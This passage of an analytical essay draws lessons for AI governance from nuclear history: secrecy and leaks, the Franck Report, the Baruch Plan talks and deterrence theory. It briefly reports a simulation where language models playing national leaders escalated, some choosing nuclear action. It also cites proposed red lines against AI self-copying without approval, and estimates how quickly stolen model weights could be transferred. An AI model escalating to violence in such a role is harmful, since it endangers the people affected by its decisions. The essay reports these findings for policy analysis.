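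Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), Szilárd correctly predicted the chain reaction and the power of the bomb, but his patent neither kept the idea secret nor alerted the military. His later secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning that it lowered Germany's odds of success as they stood at the time. It may have made little difference in the end, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Grace also doubts that Roosevelt's first committee caused the later acceleration. Hatz describes her verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best.

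That verdict seems fair. Szilárd foresaw more than almost anyone and managed to hide important results, but he could not hide the one that started the programmes. MIRI later tried secrecy too. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), it was the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. This could keep MIRI's ideas private, but it could not slow the larger laboratories, which did not depend on them.

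### How long a lead lasts

Ord studied the bomb as a case of several countries attempting the same transformative technology at once. The United States tested a bomb about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. His dates for the first five nuclear powers are:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
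| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The second Soviet date for the hydrogen bomb is the safer one, since the 1953 device got most of its power from fission.

Soviet spies passed on 10,000 typewritten pages of material, by one Soviet estimate. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British bomb report in September 1941, two months after its completion. By March 1943 Soviet scientists knew that reactors would make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, later supplied a very detailed description of the implosion design. Ord cites common estimates that the espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

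Secrecy also gave information away. Soviet scientists inferred that an American project existed when prominent physicists stopped publishing. After the war they compared two editions of the Smyth Report sentence by sentence and noticed that the second omitted a remark about reactor poisoning, a process that can shut a reactor down. They concluded from the omission that the problem was important. Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, and Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. Similarly, a company that releases a more capable AI model reveals that such a model is feasible.

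Ord infers from this record that AI safety research has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful, rather than waiting until just before AI reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Even a project as secure as Los Alamos, he argues, would probably lose its key ideas within two months to two years, so rivals would be close behind and there would be almost no time left for safety. He admits that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a supply of sympathetic recruits, but suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in the same way.

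A lead lasts for the time knowledge takes to leak plus the time a rival needs to use it, and his argument leaves out the second part. According to his own dates, the Soviet Union had the main ideas by 1945 but needed four more years to build a bomb, because it had to find uranium and build reactors and plants. A rival that stole only the ideas behind an advanced AI model would likewise need chips, electricity and probably months of training.

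Stolen model weights would remove most of that delay. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transmit in under two hours. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the model. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. This shows that weights are easy to copy, but it doesn't show how hard they are to guard, because Meta had already given them to many people. If a developer let only one gigabyte a day leave its servers, stealing 800 gigabytes would take more than two years, but a company with millions of customers has to send out far more than that. Ord's conclusion is therefore stronger for weights than for the ideas he had in mind, if the thief has the chips.

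Secrecy can harm safety work more directly. In 1942 Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it could not. They were right, but wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking. In the 1954 Pacific test whose fallout fed the campaign for a test ban, the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because American scientists had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. An AI company that kept its safety tests secret would also lose the chance for outsiders to find its mistakes.

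### The Franck Report

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret memorandum. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, and Szilárd was a member. In the memorandum, *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States "for more than a few years", because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, probably had uranium. The committee expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a nuclear weapon, and thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

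The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard for other countries to trust an American offer to ban the weapon. Even if an arms race was inevitable, the committee argued, the United States should delay its start and build up a stockpile while rivals were still unsure whether a bomb would work.

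The Franck Report did not change how the bomb was used. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) records that ten days before the report was finished, the government's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Four senior scientists, including Fermi, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender and concluded that none would work. In July, Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition that never reached President Truman, but the project's military head dismissed many of the signatories because of it. Niels Bohr had also failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was first used. The scientists' good forecasts and fame had little influence on officials who had already made up their minds.

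### The slower route into government

Scientists had more influence on arms control, although it took well over a decade. In 1957 about twenty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian village that gave its name to a long series of private conferences. Meanwhile, American physicists, economists and strategists were developing a theory of arms control in government panels, at the RAND Corporation and in a seminar run by Harvard and MIT.

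The political scientist Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), calls these Americans an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts in a subject that matters to policy, who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards of proof. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a 1957 government study of civil defence and missiles. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept building weapons. Others argued that missile defences could even make war more likely, because a state might strike first if it expected to intercept the weakened retaliation.

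In Adler's account, American experts developed these ideas, the American government adopted them for its negotiations, and they then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Pugwash was one of the places where Soviet scientists could hear the arguments. Adler finds that the expert community consisted of several factions, so experts do not need to agree on everything to have influence. But both governments also had their own reasons to avoid an expensive race in defences, and one treaty cannot show how much the ideas contributed. Experts also cannot ensure that governments keep supporting the plans they supply. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the expert networks behind American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, notes that many of those programmes eventually faltered, which other researchers have often blamed on high-level politics.

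### AI researchers speak up

Leading AI researchers have relied more on public statements. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. Two months later hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

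The evidence of an effect on policy is strongest for the 2023 sentence. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly that his government was looking at the risk very carefully. A week later he announced an international summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that acknowledged AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on what anyone could build. Britain also set up a public institute to test advanced models. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and Sunak had met the heads of the companies before the sentence appeared, so the sentence probably sped up decisions that the government was already moving toward.

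The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash more closely. Since October 2023 they have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together in private meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. That November, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments had military reasons to agree, so the agreement is weak evidence that the dialogues influenced them.

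Researchers who sign such statements do not yet share much of a theory about the danger that worries them. Adler's experts could explain which weapons made a first strike tempting and what a treaty should therefore limit. AI researchers still disagree about whether superintelligence is close, whether anyone could control it and which limit would help. Some of the most prominent signatories also run companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

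Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to do more of the technical work of arms control. Their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, is about military AI, and they think focusing on superintelligence may mean neglecting more immediate dangers. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, but nobody has a comparable way to tell whether a model will escalate a crisis. In one simulation they cite, all five language models playing national leaders escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Fujimoto and Benz call for research on verification, cooperation between adversaries and preserving human control. They point to Pugwash as a precedent for bringing AI researchers and arms control experts together.

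They acknowledge that inspections can expose a state's weaknesses, that some critics think arms control is futile, and that decades of talks have not produced a formal verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. They answer that these obstacles make the problem more urgent. Urgency does not make verification possible, but it is a good reason to start the research before governments begin to negotiate. Adler's experts also had their theory ready years before the treaty.

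### When a warning speeds the race

Warning that a technology is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Szilárd's letter won government support for uranium research, and a secret memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, launched the British programme. All of them feared a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known this.

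AI has a similar history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the field, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but the founders of both companies took the danger seriously and thought they should be the ones to build the technology.

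The usual reply is that somebody else would have had the idea anyway. Once fission became public, Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Frisch justified his own work by saying that some German had very probably had the same thought. Ord agrees that racing Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew, although signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one. The reply is convincing about ideas but less so about money and political will, which were much scarcer. The American programme idled for three years after the president heard the idea.

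The content of a warning may matter more than whether anyone gives it. A warning that an enemy may build a weapon first gives a government a reason to build faster, but a warning that the weapon may escape control and destroy whoever builds it does not, unless the government believes that its own scientists can solve the problem. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was plainly not delighted by the prospect of turning the earth into "a glowing star". However, Speer's memory may be unreliable, and Hitler already expected little benefit from the project.

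People who warn that a rival is racing can also check whether it is. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues from nuclear history that fears of an arms race are often overblown and harmful. Britain and the United States spied surprisingly little on the German bomb project until the last year of the war. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, later a founder of Pugwash, asked to leave Los Alamos because he no longer had a reason to be there. Very few of his colleagues did the same.

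## Why did international control of atomic energy fail in 1946?

Scientists who doubted that anyone could keep the bomb secret proposed international control instead. States would place atomic energy under common rules, or even common ownership, before an arms race began. The United States formally proposed such a plan in June 1946, even though it was the only country with the bomb. The plan had failed by the end of the year.

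### From Bohr to the United Nations

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill in May 1944, and Roosevelt in August, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control before the weapon was finished. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but gave no details of inspection, stages or what would happen to existing plants. Bohr left the White House believing that he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly thought he might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September the two leaders rejected his proposal and agreed to have him watched. Soviet spies had already passed the secret to Moscow, so telling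 the Soviet Union about the project would have revealed less than the two leaders thought.

That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed America's wartime science, advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years. At first Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its domestic rule in return for atomic information. By September 1945, a few days from retirement, he had dropped that condition and proposed a simple agreement in which the Soviet Union would not build bombs, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He said nothing about safeguards, and some of his cabinet colleagues thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb.

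In a joint declaration on 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, asked the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. It would work out how to exchange basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied from states that cheated. The work would go in stages, and the three governments would not share practical know-how until enforceable safeguards existed. Stalin agreed to the commission in December, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946, before the United States had decided what to propose.

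### An authority that would own the danger

Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan for international control of atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the former head of a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, taught the others the subject and drafted much of what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

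The consultants first considered inspection, then rejected it. If each country ran its own enrichment plants and reactors and promised not to make bombs, honest and dishonest programmes would look the same until nearly the last step, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. Each government would also suspect its rivals and get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed. The inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were checking, and the consultants doubted that first-rate scientists would spend their careers policing other people's laboratories.

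The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do research, including on weapons, to keep its staff ahead of any state that tried to cheat and to attract good scientists. States could still run power stations and laboratories under the Authority's licence, using fuel it supplied.

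If no government had any lawful reason to run an enrichment plant, inspectors who found one would not need to determine its purpose, which would make their task much simpler.

The consultants could not prevent a government from sending troops into the Authority's plants on its own soil, so their plan spread the plants among countries in what they called a "strategic balance". Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise this balance. If the system collapsed, every major power would have similar facilities within its borders, and none would have lost by joining. Dispersal was also meant to answer Dunn's dilemma about time by making a seizure useful as a warning. Other countries would notice troops occupying a plant, and the seizing state would still need roughly a year to make bombs in quantity. During that time the others could use their own plants or go to war.

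The design relied on a technique that never worked as hoped. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would spoil it for bombs but not for power, so the consultants left power stations under national control. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and several scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and the report conceded that a determined state could remove the denaturant. The report also didn't specify when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the existing ones would be handed to the United Nations or scrapped. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness about existing bombs was probably deliberate, since Americans disagreed about what to do with them.

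### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it was there to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with his own plan.

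| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines and plants** | The Authority owns all mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority owns dangerous plants; private firms keep most mining and refining | States keep everything |
| **American bombs** | Given up last, with no date | Given up once controls and penalties are working | Destroyed within three months |
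| **Violations** | Open seizure gives other states time to respond | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
| **Security Council veto** | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch thought that a law without a penalty was worthless, and that a great power could use its veto to escape any penalty. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, replied that the veto made no practical difference. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other states could go to war without a vote. They seem to have been right about enforcement. But the veto was also the Soviet Union's main protection at the United Nations, where the United States and its friends had a reliable majority. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko expected any controlling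 body to be "in reality, probably… American". Removing the veto would therefore have taken away Moscow's main protection while gaining the United States almost nothing. Yet Baruch had told the American public so often that the issue was vital that he could hardly give way.

The Gromyko plan was no easier to accept. The United States would have destroyed its bombs at once in return for promises, and each government would have been responsible for enforcing its own. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think the Soviet side proposed it as propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that a Soviet veto would follow. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded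 in 1957, was a much weaker body.

### Fox on control

William Fox wrote about international control before either government published a plan. His chapter "The International Control of Atomic Weapons" closes Brodie and colleagues' book and discusses the narcotics inspections that Dunn thought were the best precedent. The book relied on deterrence, whereas Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants hoped to leave states with no atomic weapons to deter each other with.

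Fox wrote that with an absolute weapon, arguments "based on relative advantage lose their point". A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from twice as many bombs. This makes a failure of control less frightening, because a state that falls behind can still build enough bombs to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating, but they see no such plateau for AI. If they are right, a state that lost a race to superintelligence could not expect to become safe by building a modest version later, and the failure of an agreement would do far more harm than it did in 1946.

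### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that the United States asked the Soviet Union to make concessions first. The Baruch Plan would have begun with a survey of atomic raw materials, including those on Soviet territory, while the United States went on making bombs. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have taken the information and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little. A map of Soviet mines and plants would also have shown the United States what to bomb in a war.

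The order of concessions mattered because the side that went first would lose if the other backed out. Suppose a government would gain *B* from a completed agreement but lose *E* if it made all its concessions and the other side then made none. It should go first only if it thinks the chance that the other side will follow through is above *E*/(*E* + *B*). If *E* and *B* are equal, this threshold is 50 per cent. If the two sides instead take turns in ten equal steps, each risks only a tenth of *E* at a time, and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. But this works only for concessions that can be divided into parts. The Soviet Union could reveal the location of a secret plant only once, and by Dunn's reasoning the last few American bombs would be worth more than all the rest.

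Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND give most weight to this inequality in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025). According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

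Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the stages were unfair, but they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes could have produced it. The strongest was Stalin, who was fully committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima and would not accept foreign inspectors moving freely around the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an old man by then and had helped to wreck the talks, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But his account fits the fact that Stalin spent heavily on the bomb while his country was still in ruins.

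Secrecy hurt the chances of agreement mostly by misleading American officials. Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium and believed he controlled nearly all of it. He told officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and few could argue because they lacked his information. Bush, Conant and Szilárd had good reasons to expect a much shorter monopoly, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Americans who expected their lead to last until the 1960s had little reason to trade it away. The lead was also smaller than it looked. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

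Domestic politics made agreement harder. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies in Canada had sought atomic secrets, possibly because Groves had leaked the story, and public support for sharing control dropped. Scientists who might have improved the American plan spent much of the year fighting to keep the army from running atomic energy at home. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the date on which they had agreed to leave, and George Kennan's "Long Telegram" from Moscow persuaded many officials that cooperation was hopeless. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, both governments were negotiating mainly to make the other look at fault. A year later even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

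The RAND explanation is compatible with Zaidi and Dafoe's as an account of what happened. The unequal terms explain why the Soviet Union refused this plan, and Stalin's determination makes it unlikely that a fairer one would have succeeded. Spies and clumsy diplomacy affected how long the failure took and who got the blame. The two explanations differ more in what they imply for future negotiations. A negotiator would conclude from the RAND account that rivals may accept a treaty if it doesn't freeze one side's advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better terms or better-informed officials would have been enough. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, real equality of power, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

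Both accounts include equality as a condition, which is awkward for AI. The superpowers took about two decades to become vulnerable to each other. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, rivals might never reach that point. Hatz also reports that in the model by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous because sacrificing a little safety can win the race.

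When persuasion failed, some Americans wanted to impose the plan. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, had also argued for threatening war. Truman did not try to impose the plan, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because his generals had few bombs and didn't know where the targets were.

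### Who would give up an AI lead first?

Several people want to try international control again, this time for AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Hatz, they accept that it would cut deeply into sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may require something on that scale. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Guerreschi leads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants the United States and China to lead a treaty. It lobbies people it thinks can reach President Trump, including J.D. Vance and Sam Altman.

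The historical record offers some support for Guerreschi's tactic. Zaidi and Dafoe found that hard-headed realists were a minority among the supporters of international control but had disproportionate influence because they held high office. They were also the first to stop supporting it. Baruch dropped the idea once the Soviet Union refused his version of it, and Truman lost interest at about the same time.

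The United States would again have the most to give up. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argues that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind in critical areas and intends to cheat. The first claim is plausible, since the state that is behind usually likes limits more than the state that is ahead, but it doesn't show that China intends to cheat. A government may want a limit because it fears losing, and then keep to it for the same reason. But American officials who believe the accusation will demand proof of Chinese compliance before they slow down, which would recreate Baruch's order of steps. For example, a treaty might start with a census of AI chips. If China had to report first, the United States would learn how well its export controls were working and could then leave the talks. To prevent this, both countries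 would have to report on the same day.

Negotiators today have an advantage over Baruch, who was bargaining over weapons that already existed. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so the leading side would be giving up only a prospect, and neither side can be sure it would win the race. Bohr wanted talks in 1944 for this reason, and it is a strong argument for negotiating early. But a vague danger frightens people less than a bombed city, and Bohr could not persuade leaders to act.

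ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* (2024) that international control failed in 1946 because governments were reluctant to surrender sovereignty. The paper recommends starting with audits and shared technical standards to build trust, and proposes an international organisation that would also fund beneficial uses of AI, so that every member had a stake. These are sensible first steps, but the paper also calls the power that states give up in arms control "largely symbolic". That is hard to reconcile with the Baruch talks, because an agreement would have required Stalin to give up the secrecy that protected his regime and his bomb project.

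### What would the authority own?

The Atomic Development Authority could have controlled atomic energy by owning a few kinds of mines and plants. An AI authority would presumably own chip factories and data centres. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they emit no radiation. Hatz also notes that controlling hardware may not be enough once somebody has released a model's weights.

An AI authority's ownership would also reach much further into ordinary life. In 1946 almost nobody had a commercial use for an enrichment plant, so the consultants could make possession itself the offence. But hospitals, banks and film studios have lawful uses for large data centres. The authority would have to own or license a large part of the computer industry, or find a size below which a data centre is harmless. That size would keep shrinking as researchers learned to train the same model with fewer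 chips.

Dispersal would work less well too. Data centres in several countries could preserve a balance, so that no member was left with nothing if the authority collapsed, but they would give much less warning. A state that seized a reactor in 1946 would still have had to build a bomb, while a state that seized a data centre with a finished model in it could start using the model the same day. The authority might split the weights among sites to bring back some delay, so that no single site could run the model. The seizing state would still have the chips and any of the authority's scientists who were its citizens.

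Members of a joint project to build superintelligence would care intensely about who gave the system instructions, a problem the consultants hardly faced. Their Authority was meant to hold dangerous material and keep it out of use, whereas a joint project would have the most powerful system in the world and every reason to run it. The Soviet Union's fear that an international body would turn out to be American would also be hard to dispel in other countries today if most of the engineers and data centres were in the United States.

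*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids this problem by proposing that states postpone superintelligence instead of building it together. It acknowledges that the political will to do so does not exist yet. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later nuclear record supports this view, since states accepted many partial limits after 1946 but never international ownership. Partial limits may not be enough for superintelligence, though, if a single secret project could decide the outcome.

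### How long a shock lasts

International control of atomic energy got surprisingly far in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants were practical people, three of them company executives, and they proposed that the United States hand its most powerful weapon to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to several conditions that happened to coincide. Hiroshima had convinced the public and officials that the next war would destroy cities. The war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, governments were already building new international institutions, and the atomic scientists were national heroes with a plan to promote. People who now dismiss an international AI authority as unthinkable may be judging by what is possible in normal times.

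But public support for international control was shallow even at its height. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. The following month, 67 per cent liked the idea of the great powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, which might have produced that result.

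Hiroshima frightened Americans into considering international control, but it also convinced Stalin that he had to have the bomb. A demonstration of what superintelligence could do might likewise lead citizens to demand limits while governments spend far more on developing it.

Preparation took up most of the time. Because the bomb was secret until August 1945, hardly anyone had thought seriously about controlling it, and the first detailed plan was not ready until March 1946. By then the spy scandal had broken, Kennan had sent his telegram, and Churchill had given his iron curtain speech. Baruch then spent three more months revising the plan.

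## What did nuclear deterrence rest on, and could AI undo it?

When the talks of 1946 failed, the great powers had little to rely on except the threat of retaliation. Bernard Brodie had already explained how that threat might prevent war. Later strategists argued that it would work only if a state's weapons could survive an attack, its orders could still get through, and its rival believed it would retaliate. Advanced AI could affect all three conditions.

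### Brodie's eight propositions

In his first chapter for the book by Brodie and colleagues, Brodie set out eight propositions about the bomb:

1. One to ten bombs can destroy any city in the world.
2. No adequate defence exists, and there is very little prospect of one.
3. The bomb greatly extends the range of existing aircraft, since a single bomb is worth a one-way flight.
4. A superior air force cannot guarantee security.
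5. Having more bombs does not guarantee strategic superiority.
6. Saboteurs might smuggle bombs into a country, but people should not exaggerate the danger.
7. The world has plenty of uranium, given how much destruction a little of it can cause.
8. Other countries will be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years.

The second proposition contradicted most senior officers, who expected someone to develop a defence, as had happened with earlier weapons. Brodie pointed to the defence of London against the V-1, a German flying bomb. On the best day, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101. If the other four had been atomic bombs, he wrote, "London survivors would not have considered the record good." He agreed with Fox on the fifth proposition, that once 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy an enemy's economy, another 4,000 add very little.

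Several of these propositions seem to favour whoever strikes first, and Oppenheimer had called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors". In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. He added to Dunn's case for retaliation that a good chance of it, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. He concluded that the United States' first priority had to be guaranteeing that it could hit back. Until then the military's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

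Brodie also considered when an aggressor would have least to fear. A state might gain a monopoly by secretly violating a treaty, or get far ahead in the means of delivering bombs. It might also take advantage of the whole American executive being in one city, where a single bomb could throw the response into confusion. People who worry about AI and deterrence have returned to all three possibilities.

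### Surviving the first blow

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after an enemy attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," wrote Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. The paper, which became famous when *Foreign Affairs* published a version of it in 1959, disputed the assumption of most commentators at the time that war was irrational simply because both superpowers had hydrogen bombs.

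The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, the chance of at least one surviving would be about one in a million. The attacker could aim a thousand warheads at each bomber. If each warhead had only a 1.6 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, a given bomber would survive about once in ten million attacks, and at least one of the ten would survive about once in a million.

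Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force has to:

- operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory;
- get past the enemy's defences;
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

An enemy can prevent a retaliatory strike by stopping it at any one stage. Wohlstetter also thought that people were too easily reassured. Official figures showed that about 4 per cent of American bombers were in the air on average, including aircraft without bombs, but many people believed that a third were airborne and ready at any time.

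His fears about Soviet missiles proved premature. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launchers for long-range missiles. But his distinction shaped what the United States built, including missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Once both sides had a second-strike capability, they were in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted enough weapons to survive a first strike that the United States could still kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Brodie's fifth proposition implied that further weapons would matter little, yet by the mid-1980s the superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Some were insurance against a first strike, and many were aimed at the enemy's weapons.

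A force that can survive an attack also makes false alarms less dangerous, because its commanders can wait. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, considered how a war might start by accident. *Air Force Magazine* introduced his article with a plea for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

### Threats that leave something to chance

Under MAD, a state that launches first against an enemy with a second-strike capability will be destroyed in return, so its threat to do so for the sake of an ally is hard to believe. Schelling answered that the state can instead threaten to create a risk of nuclear war. Similarly, a man in a small boat will not convince his companion that he means to drown them both, but he can start rocking the boat. Even a small risk can deter. Suppose a challenger values a disputed territory at 1 and would lose 1,000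 in a nuclear war. If fighting over the territory brings even a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the challenger does better to leave it alone.

The political scientist Peter Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that fear of unintended escalation is what preserves peace among nuclear powers. In his model, a war can end at any moment, either in a conventional victory or in a nuclear exchange that nobody planned. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and *α* a number that sets how fast wars end conventionally. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

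*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

If *n* is a tenth of *α*, the chance is 2.4 per cent when the two sides are equally strong, but only 0.9 per cent when one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning, because lopsided wars end sooner. Schram infers that nuclear risk can make states more aggressive, because they want to finish quickly, and he sees this in the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956. By the same reasoning, military AI that gave one side a quick victory would reduce the risk of nuclear war. However, Schram leaves to future research the possibility that faster decisions cause escalation, which is a common worry about AI.

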